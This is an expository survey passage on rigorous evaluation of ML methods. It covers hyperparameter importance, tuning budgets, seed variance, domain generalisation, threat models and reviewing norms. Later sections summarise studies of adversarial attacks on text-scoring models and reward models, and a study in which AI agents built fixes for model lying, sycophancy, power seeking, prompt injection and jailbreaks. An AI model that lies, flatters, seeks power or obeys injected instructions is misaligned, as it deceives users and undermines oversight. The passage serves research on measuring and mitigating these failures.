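Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) summarises a search over many hyperparameters at once. It divides the variance of the scores into shares for each hyperparameter and each combination of them. Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter (2023), in *PED-ANOVA*, give the calculation for a single hyperparameter d. If f(x) is the score at settings x, and x is equally likely to be anywhere in the search ranges, then

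$$m=\mathbb{E}[f(x)],\qquad f_d(x_d)=\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid x_d],\qquad v_d=\mathbb{E}\left[(f_d(x_d)-m)^2\right]$$

Here m is the average score over all settings, and f_d(x_d) is the average score when hyperparameter d is fixed at x_d and the others vary. The variance of those averages is v_d, and dividing it by the total variance of f gives the share of the variance attributed to d.

An invented search over two hyperparameters shows how this works:

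| | Weight decay 0.0001 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 50% | 52% |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 46% | 56% |

The average score is 51% and the total variance is 13. The columns average 48% and 54%, so weight decay alone accounts for a variance of 9, or 69% of the total. Both rows average 51%, so the learning rate alone accounts for none. The remaining 31% comes from the interaction between the two. Someone who looked only at the individual shares might leave the learning rate at 0.01 and never get above 52%.

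Real searches rarely cover every combination of settings. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) describes the usual solution, which is to fit a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to the results and divide the variance of its predictions among the hyperparameters and their combinations. The shares add up to one. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) calls this a standard tool for analysing a finished search. The shares don't show how large the effects are. If every difference in the table were a hundred times smaller, weight decay's share would still be 69%, so a paper should also report the range of scores.

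The shares also depend heavily on the search ranges. A few settings at which training fails can produce most of the variance, even though no developer would use them. *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019) reports that a few combinations with very high errors made every individual hyperparameter look unimportant, and suggests restricting the analysis to the best configurations. Watanabe and colleagues constructed a function of four variables in which the variable with the largest effect over the whole range has the smallest effect near the optimum. Importance near the optimum is the relevant measure of how much a method loses at nearby settings.

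Watanabe and colleagues estimate a hyperparameter's importance by comparing two groups of good configurations, such as the best half and the best tenth. If its values are distributed very differently in the two groups, the hyperparameter matters for getting from good to excellent results. Their program handled 100,000 results in under a second, while the original method would take an estimated week or more. However, their method uses only which group each configuration belongs to and ignores how much the configurations differ in performance.

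*HyperSHAP* (2025) instead uses Shapley values, which average each hyperparameter's contribution over every order in which a developer could tune them. Suppose the developer in the example starts at 50%, with both settings low. Tuning the learning rate gains nothing if done first and 4 points if done after weight decay, so its Shapley value is 2 of the 6 points available. In the paper's experiments, tuning only the two hyperparameters that HyperSHAP ranked highest gave clearly better results than tuning the two that functional ANOVA ranked highest. That is a good reason to use HyperSHAP to decide what to tune, but it doesn't show how badly a method performs with poorly chosen settings.

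### The best score at each tuning budget

A paper that reports only its best result leaves readers guessing how many settings the developer had to try. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose plotting the expected best validation score after n random trials. A developer who has already run a random search can estimate it without training anything else:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*]=\sum_v v\left(\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\right)$$

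P̂(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less. Raising it to the power n gives the probability that all n trials score v or less, and subtracting the second term leaves the probability that the best of them scores exactly v.

Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of a logistic regression classifier and a convolutional neural network on the task of sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the neural network did for larger budgets. Researchers with different budgets could therefore disagree about which model is better, and reporting the budget would resolve the disagreement.

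The formula is slightly pessimistic. If four trials score 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%, it gives 50.6% for the best of two, because it allows the same trial to count twice. Averaging over the six pairs of different trials gives 51.7%. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove that the original estimate is too low on average and give the corrected version. With B trials in order from lowest to highest score V₍₁₎ to V₍B₎, it is

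$$\hat U_n=\sum_{j=n}^{B}\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\,V_{(j)}$$

In a simulation with 25 trials per method, the error made the original formula rank two text classifiers in the wrong order at budgets of 20 to 25. Tang and colleagues also tested 95% confidence intervals made by resampling the trials. With 50 trials and a budget of 20, the intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. A developer should therefore run many more trials than the largest budget on the plot.

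For a robust training method, the score should be validation accuracy under a strong attack, and configurations below a minimum clean accuracy shouldn't count. Both formulas assume independent trials, so they don't apply to a Bayesian search like the one Kaulen and colleagues used.

### Sensitivity across several tasks

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a method relies on separate tuning for each task. They rescale the scores on each task so that the 5th percentile of all results becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. If Γ(e, h) is the rescaled score on task e with settings h, the sensitivity over a set of tasks E is

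$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\max_h \Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\Gamma(e,h)$$

The first term is the average score when the developer tunes each task separately, and the second is the average score of the best single choice for all tasks. Suppose one choice scores 0.9 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. Separate tuning gives an average of 0.90, the best single choice gives 0.75, and the sensitivity is 0.15.

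Adkins and colleagues applied this to the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and to variants that rescale its inputs or training signals. They tried 625 settings of PPO with 200 runs each, and the whole study took more than 4.3 million runs. The variants that scored higher than PPO after tuning were also more sensitive to their hyperparameters, and the others scored about the same as PPO. Researchers had expected rescaling to make PPO easier to tune.

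A change can make a method more sensitive to hyperparameters and still improve its score with the best single setting. Sensitivity, Φ, is the score with hyperparameters tuned separately for each task minus the score with the best single setting for all tasks. If a change raises the tuned score by more than it raises Φ, the single-setting score also rises. If Φ rises by more, the single-setting score falls, and only people who tune for each task benefit. A paper should report both the tuned score and Φ, because a method that does equally badly at every setting has a sensitivity of zero.

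Φ has two limitations as a measure of reliability. If a method works only in a narrow range of hyperparameter values, but that range is the same for every task, Φ is zero even though a small error in choosing them ruins the result. Random variation also inflates Φ, because choosing the best setting separately for each task benefits more from luck than choosing one setting for all tasks. With 200 runs per setting this hardly matters, but with one or two it could make a noisy method look sensitive to its hyperparameters.

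### When the search range decides the winner

All these measures depend on ranges that the developer chooses. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) show in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that this choice can change a conclusion. They compared three optimisers for training a network on CIFAR-10: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGD with momentum, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. They first repeated an earlier study's search, which tuned the learning rate but left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and Adam did worse than the other two. When they also tuned ε, a constant in Adam's formula, all three did about equally well.

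Confidence intervals did not predict the reversal, because they describe how results vary within one search, not what a different search would find. Adam divides each weight's step by a measure of its recent gradients plus ε. Cooper and colleagues ended up searching values of ε between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², which are so large that the divisor is practically the same for every weight, and Adam then behaves much like SGD with momentum. The results therefore reversed partly because the two searches used different definitions of Adam.

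To rule out such reversals, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that can choose any permitted search, rerun it and discard results, within a time limit t. A way of drawing conclusions is safe if the demon can't reliably get a researcher to believe a claim in one case and its opposite in another. In logical notation, where ◇ₜ means "the demon can bring it about within time t" and B means "the researcher concludes", this is

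$$\neg\left(\Diamond_t B\,p\;\wedge\;\Diamond_t B\,\neg p\right)$$

Their practical remedy is to run K × R random trials, split them into R groups of K, and draw a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that this is safe if

$$R\ge\sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}}$$

The constant γ limits how much the permitted searches may differ, so that none makes any setting more than e^γ times as likely as another does. For a demon with time for 1,000 trials and groups of ten, γ = 0.1 requires 17 groups, or 170 trials. Raising γ to 1 allows a factor of only 2.7 but requires 1,485 groups, or 14,850 trials, far more than the demon has time for.

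The theorem can't cover the disagreement that motivated it, because there is no finite γ between a search that fixes ε and one that tries other values. The theorem also guarantees only that conclusions won't contradict each other, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, so a researcher who never concludes anything satisfies it.

In their test, they replaced unanimity with a threshold. They ran 200 trials for each optimiser, drew 10,000 small samples from those trials, and counted how often most of a sample supported each conclusion. About 79% of the samples supported the conclusion that SGD is not better than Adam. They would accept that conclusion with a threshold of 75% but conclude nothing with 80%, so the result depends on the threshold, which the researcher also chooses.

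Their advice on hyperparameter ranges is more useful than the theorem. They recommend explaining how the ranges were chosen and widening them until performance starts to worsen. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, repeats that no single defence suits every task and that a reproducible result isn't necessarily reliable. For robust training, a good check is to rerun the comparison with a second, defensible set of ranges and see whether the same method wins.

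### How many seeds a small gain needs

Even with fixed settings, the seed changes the initial weights, the order of the training images and the starting points of the training attack. Suppose a new method beats its baseline by 0.5 points on average, over three seeds per method, and each method's results have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With n seeds per method and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is

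$$0.5\pm t\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}}$$

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger when there are fewer runs. For three seeds per method it is 2.78 and the square root is 0.33, so the interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.4. The new method might be slightly worse than the baseline or almost three times as much better as the average suggests.

With seven seeds per method, t falls to 2.18 and the interval extends 0.47 points either way, so the interval around a measured gain of 0.5 would just exclude zero. But the measured gain varies between experiments, so if the true gain is 0.5, an experiment of this size has only about a 57% chance of producing an interval entirely above zero. Raising that chance to 80% takes eleven or twelve seeds per method.

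A standard deviation estimated from a few runs is itself uncertain. If three runs have a standard deviation of 0.4, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.5. Pang and colleagues trained their improved version of TRADES with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.10 points under AutoAttack at a limit of 8/255, and 0.24 at a limit of 0.031. The two limits are almost identical, so much of the difference may be chance.

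Those five runs also help readers judge small differences elsewhere in the paper. At 0.031, the average was 54.28%, while the paper's main results give 54.64% for the same settings, without a standard deviation. If other results vary as much, a difference of a few tenths of a point between single runs is weak evidence of a real effect. This applies to the gain of 0.25 points that Pang and colleagues found with mild label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less certain of each label. The 5.8-point difference from weight decay is far too large to be explained by the seed.

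Repeating the training with different seeds doesn't account for the choice of test images. Even with 10,000 images, the sampling error is about 0.5 points, which is more than the variation between seeds in these experiments. Comparing two methods on the same images removes part of this error, but an interval calculated from seeds alone applies only to that test set.

### When each run costs too much to repeat

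The 2025 and 2026 papers discussed earlier vary in how often they repeat experiments, from three seeds for the checks on certified training to no reported repeats for the ablations of fail-closed alignment.

With large language models, researchers often repeat the test instead of the training. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran every combination of model, attack and benchmark with ten seeds and reported 95% intervals. Each run took between half an hour and ten hours on one graphics processor, far less than training a model takes. One attack succeeded 42% of the time (±2 points) against a model after its first stage of safety-relevant training, and 75% of the time (±2 points) after the second. The narrow intervals are good evidence that the second set of weights is more vulnerable to this attack than the first. But they don't show how much the result would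 change if someone repeated the training, so they can't establish that the second stage generally makes models less robust.

A developer who can do only a few training runs should use them for the comparison that the paper's main claim depends on, usually the full method against the tuned baseline. For language models, repeating only the safety training from the same starting weights is much less work than training from scratch. These repeated runs are enough to support a claim about making that particular model safer, but not a claim about models in general.

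Pooling variance estimates across variants helps when a paper tests many of them. With two seeds for each of two methods and a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the 95% confidence interval for their difference extends 1.7 points either way. If the developer has two seeds for each of eight variants and can assume that all have the same variance, pooling narrows this to 0.9 points, about the same as using three seeds per method without pooling. The assumption needs checking because some robust training methods are less stable than others.

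A developer who can afford only one run per method can estimate the variation between runs on a smaller model to get a rough idea of which differences to ignore. If the standard deviation is 0.4 points, single runs of two equally good methods will differ by more than 1.1 points about one time in twenty. Larger models may vary more or less than small ones, so the developer should present a lead of half a point as a result about the two trained networks rather than about the methods.

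## Testing the method in other settings

A gain that holds across random seeds on CIFAR-10 may still disappear when the dataset, task, architecture, model size, threat model or type of data shift changes. For each of these changes, the table gives an example of a result that didn't carry over.

| What changes | A result that changed with it |
| --- | --- |
| Dataset | Without a strong weight penalty, group DRO gained 16.9 points on Waterbirds and nothing on CelebA |
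| Task | The strong penalty helped group DRO classify images, but not pairs of sentences |
| Architecture | DDi gained robustness faster than PGD training in smooth networks without batch normalisation, but did worse with ReLU and batch normalisation |
| Scale | Training with DeepPoly's bounds beat MTL-IBP on 1.25 million parameters, but needs too much computation for 17.2 million |
| Threat model | After common tuning, MTL-IBP led IBP on CIFAR-10 by 8.4 points at 2/255 and 0.1 at 8/255 |
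| Kind of data shift | Most methods for protecting the worst group lost accuracy when the mix of species inside that group changed |

Switching to another image dataset takes the least work, but ten image datasets may test less than two different tasks. The ten experiments usually share an architecture, pretrained weights and a pixel limit, so whatever made the method work on the first dataset probably helps on the others too. Suppose the gains in k settings have the same variance and every pair of them has correlation ρ. Their average is then only as precise as an average over

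$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent settings. With an invented correlation of 0.8, ten image datasets are worth about 1.2 independent settings. Two different tasks with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 1.8. Nobody knows the real correlations, and two tasks are still very few. The ten datasets are also better evidence for someone who only wants to classify images of the same sort.

### Fixed or retuned hyperparameters

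Suppose a developer tunes a method on CIFAR-10 and then tests it on photographed house numbers. If it beats the baseline with the same learning rate, weight decay and loss weights, other people can reasonably try those values without a hyperparameter search. If it beats the baseline only after a new search, they should expect the gain only if they search too. The sensitivity measure of Adkins and colleagues is one way to quantify how much a method's performance depends on retuning. Kaulen and colleagues ran a separate search for every setting, so their results support claims about retuned methods.

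The evidence a practitioner needs depends on the data they have. Someone with labelled images from their own application, a strong attack and enough compute can retune the method, so they need to know how well it performs after a hyperparameter search of a given size. A hospital that wants its classifier to work on scans from machines it hasn't bought yet can't tune on those scans. It needs evidence that the method works with fixed hyperparameters, or with a tuning rule that uses only the data it already has, so it can't rely on results obtained by tuning on the shifted data.

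### Domain generalisation since DomainBed

In domain generalisation, a developer trains a classifier on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings of the same objects, and wants it to work on a domain missing from the training data, such as sketches. By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods, but they had tested them on different datasets and networks, and some didn't report how they had chosen the hyperparameters.

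*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed and used it to compare eight methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all training domains together. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used seven image datasets, held out each domain in turn, and tried 20 random configurations of each method. They repeated the entire study twice, with new configurations as well as new seeds, and trained 45,900 networks in all.

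On average across the datasets, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point. This result held in a later version with fourteen algorithms. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier results on four datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning explain this, and accept that some of the other methods might also benefit from them.

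They chose hyperparameters by three different rules, and the choice of rule could matter more than the choice of method. The clearest case is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is meant to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. The table gives its accuracy on Coloured MNIST, a set of digits whose colours correlate with the labels differently in each domain.

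| Images used to choose hyperparameters | Ordinary training | IRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-back images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Held-back images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM leads by 11.7 points when tuned on the test domain but trails slightly when tuned on images like those in training. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that DomainBed's search may therefore understate many methods, because misleading correlations in the validation images lead it to pick the wrong network. That fairly describes what happened to IRM here. But practitioners face the same misleading images, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete. The 2022 paper in effect accepts this by proposing its own selection rule.

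*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) identifies two further ways for information about the test domain to leak in. Developers may have chosen the search ranges with the test results in mind. Most networks also start from weights pretrained on a large labelled collection of photographs, which may include images similar to those in the "unseen" domain. The paper recommends starting from weights pretrained without labels and testing each trained network on several unseen domains instead of one.

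Ordinary training has mostly stayed near the top in later experiments. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites similar findings on other benchmarks. It also cites ERM++, a more heavily tuned form of ordinary training whose developers report that it beat all recent methods on DomainBed. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran ordinary training and a method called IB-ERM on TerraIncognita, a dataset of wild animal photographs from cameras at different locations. IB-ERM's published lead was 10.3 points (56.4% accuracy against 46.1%). In the reruns, its lead was 1.3 points (50.3% against 49.0%), with a reported uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8 points on each accuracy. On another dataset, Office-Home, the rerun of IB-ERM was 1.5 points behind ordinary training.

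However, *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* proves that ordinary training on pooled data is not the best choice when the right label for the same input differs between domains. For example, two laboratories might calibrate their machines differently, so that the same blood reading is normal in one and abnormal in the other. A classifier that doesn't know which laboratory sent the reading has to give the same answer for both, while one that uses this information can do better. In most of DomainBed's datasets, the style of the pictures changes between domains but the correct labels don't, so results on them provide little evidence about shifts like the one between laboratories. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) extends the comparison to models that combine several kinds of input, and gives DomainBed's finding as the reason.

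### Robustness to several threat models

Robustness to one set of changes to an image need not extend to another. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* considers three separate limits on changes to CIFAR-10 images: at most 0.03 for any one value, 0.5 for the Euclidean length of the change, and 12 for the sum of the absolute changes. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.03 gives a length of about 1.7 and a sum of about 92, well above the other two limits. A change of length 0.5 can alter a single value by 0.5, about 17 times the first limit. Adversarial training against only one of these limits therefore leaves out many of the changes that the others allow.

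*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* describes two simple remedies that Tramèr and Boneh proposed in 2019. In both, the developer attacks each training image under every limit on the allowed changes, then trains either on the most harmful result or on all of them. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh found that robustness to small changes of every pixel interfered with robustness under the other two limits. The paper adds a third remedy, a single attack that at each step tries one move suited to each limit and keeps the move that raises the loss most.

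An image counts as correct only if the network withstands the attacks under all three limits. The single attack raised this accuracy from 40.6% with the simpler remedies to 47.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 42.1% to 58.4% on MNIST. The paper reports that the simpler remedies were hard to tune and gave uneven protection that varied with the dataset, so a developer can't assume that a balance that works on one dataset will work on another.

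Later benchmarks added attacks that can't be defined by a limit on pixel changes. Talluri reports that Dai and colleagues built MultiRobustBench in 2023, with 16 models and nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the most harmful attack, every evaluated model did worse than random guessing, even where average robustness had improved. This result depends heavily on the strength of the strongest attacks, since no classifier can withstand a large enough change. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models under several limits, worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below the average. As in the tests of TAR, an average understates the threat from an attacker who can choose which attack to use.

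### Training on edits and testing on insertions

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, varied both the attack and the model's job. They studied three kinds of language model that score text. A retriever finds passages that match a search query, a reranker sorts those passages, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers while the chatbot is being trained. Failure is easy to define in all three. For example, an attack on the text succeeds if an irrelevant passage ranks first or if the worse of two answers scores higher.

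Some of the attacks edit the text step by step, such as HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. Others insert an unrelated sentence or the search query itself. Tamber and colleagues trained each kind of model against one type of manipulation at a time, and then against a combination. The table shows the average number of edits HotFlip needed (higher is better) and how often an inserted sentence raised the score of a good text (lower is better). A failed HotFlip attack counts as 512 edits, the maximum allowed.

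| Model and training | Edits HotFlip needed | Inserted sentences that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retriever, ordinary | 16.2 | 31.2% |
| Retriever, against HotFlip | 18.4 | 30.2% |
| Retriever, against insertions | 16.0 | 10.2% |
| Retriever, combined | 24.2 | 10.4% |
| Reranker, ordinary | 61.8 | 21.1% |
| Reranker, against HotFlip | 178 | 21.8% |
| Reranker, against insertions | 52.4 | 0.2% |
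| Reranker, combined | 151 | 0.3% |
| Reward model, ordinary | 93.8 | 2.33% |
| Reward model, against HotFlip | 258 | 2.04% |
| Reward model, against insertions | 142 | 0.03% |
| Reward model, combined | 272 | 0.03% |

Training against HotFlip nearly tripled the number of edits needed to fool the reranker and the reward model, but hardly changed how often inserted sentences succeeded. Testing only token replacements would not have shown this. PGD training, which alters the numbers that represent each token, did little better against insertions, lowering their success rate on the reranker only from 21.1% to 20.1%.

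In the other direction, training against insertions made the reward model harder to attack with HotFlip but the reranker slightly easier. The three kinds of model also differ in architecture, size and training data, so these results can't show which of those differences matters. They do show that a result for rerankers is weak evidence about reward models, even when the attack and the training method are the same.

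Combined training included both of those attacks, so its good results in both columns are weaker evidence that its protection generalises than results on an attack that none of the training used. In one such attack, another language model proposes plausible replacement words. Against it, combined training raised the average number of edits from 33.9 to 44.0 for the retriever, from 87.6 to 116 for the reranker and from 48.6 to 83.1 for the reward model. Some protection therefore carried over to a new attack of a similar kind, although the attacker still succeeded at least 92% of the time within a deliberately large budget.

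Tamber and colleagues also tested the method at a larger scale without retuning it. They tuned the strength of the training on a reward model with 3 billion parameters, reused the same values for one with 8 billion, and then trained chatbots with the larger reward models. An AI judge preferred the chatbot trained with the robust reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 42.6%, with ties in the rest. Under a stronger penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The gains are small but statistically significant. The smaller and larger reward models both come from the Llama family, so the test covers a change in scale but not in architecture.

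### What "reliably" rests on in one study

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as lying under pressure and giving in to a user's false belief. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly trained a small open model, for about half an hour at a time, and tried to improve the model's score on three to five benchmarks. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

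Those percentages come from benchmarks that the agents were optimising, so the held-out tests matter more. For each behaviour, Chen and colleagues kept back one benchmark that the agents never saw. In all ten cases, the method with the highest score on the other benchmarks beat the untrained model on the held-out one. If training made no difference and the cases were independent, that would happen by chance about one time in 1,000. Comparison with an untrained model is a weak test, though, because it shows only that the training helped.

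Some of the held-out benchmarks are also similar to the ones the agents were optimising on. The test for power seeking used new games from a collection the agents were already optimising on, and the privacy test used another part of the same benchmark. In another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues explain that they wanted new data that would show the same underlying fault. For example, lying under pressure and lying because someone told the model to are different faults, and they tested only for the first.

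Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains remained. In four of the ten cases the larger model came from a different family, so architecture and scale changed together. But they had used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test on larger models, and then scored those models on the same benchmark. They ran a cleaner test with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to another over several turns to provoke bad behaviour. They had not used Petri to choose the methods, and the trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every behaviour and length of conversation.

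The most useful experiment for choosing settings had each team of agents optimise for a single benchmark instead of a variety. One team used a test of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document take over the model. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On the main study's two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on the second. Three more teams each optimised for one jailbreak benchmark, and the average change on benchmarks they hadn't optimised for was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Success on one benchmark was therefore almost no evidence of success on another, even for the same behaviour.

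Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work, wrote in its summary that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities. But in the paper, scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. The check for lost capability didn't flag these drops because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and in the version without "Reliably" in its title they claim only that the methods "largely" preserve capability. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

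The evidence for "reliably" is therefore limited to ten behaviours, small models and comparisons with no training. The second title fits this evidence better because it omits the word and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, meaning those that existing benchmarks can already measure.

### Counting wins and measuring gains

Papers often sum up results like these by counting wins. Suppose a new method beats its baseline in six of eight settings. If the methods were equally good and the settings independent, the chance of at least six wins would be

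$$\frac{\binom{8}{6}+\binom{8}{7}+\binom{8}{8}}{2^8}=\frac{28+8+1}{256}\approx 14\%$$

A tally of wins is weaker evidence when the settings are related. If the eight settings are really four pairs of near-duplicates that always agree, six wins amount to three out of four, and the chance of doing at least that well when the methods are equal rises to 31%. Six wins out of eight also don't show that the methods are equal. A method that wins in three quarters of all settings would win seven or more of eight, enough for significance at the 5% level, only 37% of the time.

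A tally also ignores the size of each gain. The next table compares four of the methods in DomainBed with ordinary training, using validation images from the training domains. CORAL matches the averages and correlations of a network's features across domains, and Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains.

| Method | Datasets won, of seven | Average gain | Worst result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
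| CORAL | 5 | +0.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Mixup | 4 | +0.1 points | −1.6 points |
| IRM | 2 | −0.9 points | −5.5 points |
| Group DRO | 1 | −1.4 points | −7.5 points |

One of CORAL's five wins is 98.1% against 98.0% on rotated digits, a dataset that can't distinguish the methods because they all score about 98%. Group DRO, which greatly improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, does about as well as ordinary training on several datasets but scores 7.5 points lower on DomainNet. Most of that gap disappears when its results are averaged across datasets.

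One large gain can also raise a method's average enough to hide its losses on other datasets. With hyperparameters chosen on the test domain, IRM has a slightly higher average than ordinary training over the seven datasets because it gains 11.7 points on Coloured MNIST. On the other six, it is 1.8 points lower on average.

The spread of the gains shows how little the average says about the next dataset. If ḡ is the average gain over k settings and s the standard deviation of the gains, the 95% interval for the gain in one new setting is

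$$\bar g \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

CORAL's gains have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and t is 2.45 for seven settings. The interval for its average gain over all such datasets runs from about −0.4 to 0.8 points. For a single new dataset it runs from −1.4 to 1.8, and a practitioner with one dataset needs this wider interval. Both calculations treat the seven datasets as a random sample of the ones people will use. They aren't a random sample, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

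The result in the worst setting is worth reporting separately because some users may be in that setting. But the measured result tends to be too low, because the setting was picked for its low result. If a method performs the same as its baseline in every setting and each measured gain has a standard error of 0.5 points, the lowest of ten gains will average about −0.8 points. Repeating the worst setting with new seeds and reporting those runs separately removes this bias.

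### Choosing settings in advance and reporting failures

Developers who choose which settings to report after seeing the results can make a method look better than it is. If two equally good methods are compared in twelve settings, the new one will win in about six. A developer who reports those six wins and only two of the losses can claim six wins out of eight. Developers can prevent this by listing the settings before the first comparison, or by leaving one or two settings unused until the method is final.

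The choice of test settings should follow from the claim. A developer who claims that a method works for image classifiers in general needs to test it on at least one other architecture, scale and threat model, as well as more datasets. If several of these change at once, a success supports a broader claim but a failure is hard to explain, so it helps to include settings that differ from the original in only one respect.

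Each setting must also be able to show a difference. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 5% and 90% and a person had checked about 25 examples and answers. They required at least 25 graded samples, which is low because it gives a margin of error of about 20 points for a score near 50%. Their benchmarks average around 200 samples, which reduces the margin to about 7 points. Among the models that met these conditions, they chose the one with the most room to improve. That is sensible for finding a fix, but gains on a model with an obvious fault are probably larger than gains on a typical one.

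When a method fails in one setting, the developer should first retune both the method and the baseline there. If the gain returns, the hyperparameters were the problem, and the paper can say that the method needs retuning for such data. If it doesn't, the method's scope is limited, and the paper should say so next to the main claim. For one of Tamber and colleagues' models, such a statement might read: "Training against HotFlip nearly triples the number of edits HotFlip needs to fool this reranker, but does not protect it against inserted sentences."

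A limit on a method's scope is still a guess if it was chosen after seeing the results. Suppose a method succeeds on five image datasets and fails on two text datasets, and the developer then claims only that it works on images. Some other difference between the datasets, such as their size or number of classes, might explain the failures equally well. A small image dataset with few classes, chosen before anyone runs the method on it, would be a first test of the narrower claim.

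## What reviewers ask for and how authors answer

Peer reviewers decide whether a paper's proofs, attacks and experiments are enough to support its claims. At the main machine-learning conferences, several reviewers score each paper, the authors reply, and an area chair weighs the reviews. The conferences publish their criteria and many of the reviews are public, so readers can compare the criteria with what reviewers ask for.

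### What the rules require

The three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, all ask whether a paper supports its claims, but none requires both a proof and an experiment. NeurIPS (2026) lists theoretical analysis and experimental results as examples of support for general papers. Reviewers should judge papers submitted as theory mainly on whether the proofs are correct, and shouldn't penalise them for having no experiments.

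Authors choose the type of contribution when they submit and can't change it later. This matters for robust training because many papers combine a theorem with a new method. The counterexample to PGD's descent guarantee could be submitted on its own as theory. But if a paper also claims that its new method trains more robust networks, the theorem doesn't prove that claim, so reviewers have good reason to ask for experiments, whichever type the authors chose.

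NeurIPS also has a paper type for negative results. These papers must analyse the failure and contradict a widely held view. An outsider who attacks a published defence and fails to break it would have trouble meeting the second condition, because the result confirms what the developers claimed. But readers need to know about such failed attacks before they trust the defence.

NeurIPS tells reviewers to weigh a paper's assumptions against the novelty of its result and the norms of the literature. This is more lenient than asking whether the assumptions hold for the networks in the experiments. If most papers in an area assume a smooth loss, another paper can assume it too, even if it trains ReLU networks.

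ICML (2026) asks reviewers to score soundness separately from significance. For soundness, proofs must be correct and rest on reasonable assumptions, and experiments must be well designed. A modest claim with good evidence can therefore get the highest mark for soundness. However, the overall recommendation also depends on impact, so authors who narrow a claim to fit their evidence may make their paper sounder but less likely to be accepted. ICML lists "limited evaluation" as a weakness that a weakly accepted paper may have and "weak evaluation" as a reason to reject, and leaves reviewers to decide which applies.

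In the guide for its 2026 conference, ICLR (2025) tells reviewers that failing to beat the best existing method is not in itself a reason to reject a paper. Reviewers may ask for more experiments, but these should be limited in scope and test the existing results more thoroughly. Authors don't have to compare their method with work published in the two months before the deadline.

ICLR's guide also includes two sample reviews of reinforcement learning papers, and most of the requests in them would also apply to a paper on robust training. The favourable reviewer asks for results with and without the proposed improvements in several environments, the effect of changing a central hyperparameter, and a comparison of running times. The unfavourable reviewer objects that the experiments used too few runs, that the authors may not have tuned the baseline, and that they gave every method the same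 step size, which might favour their own.

Reviewers for the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) judge whether accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports a paper's claims, and whether some of TMLR's readers would be interested in the paper. Authors who lack evidence for a broad claim can therefore either run more experiments or narrow the claim.

### What reviewers ask for in practice

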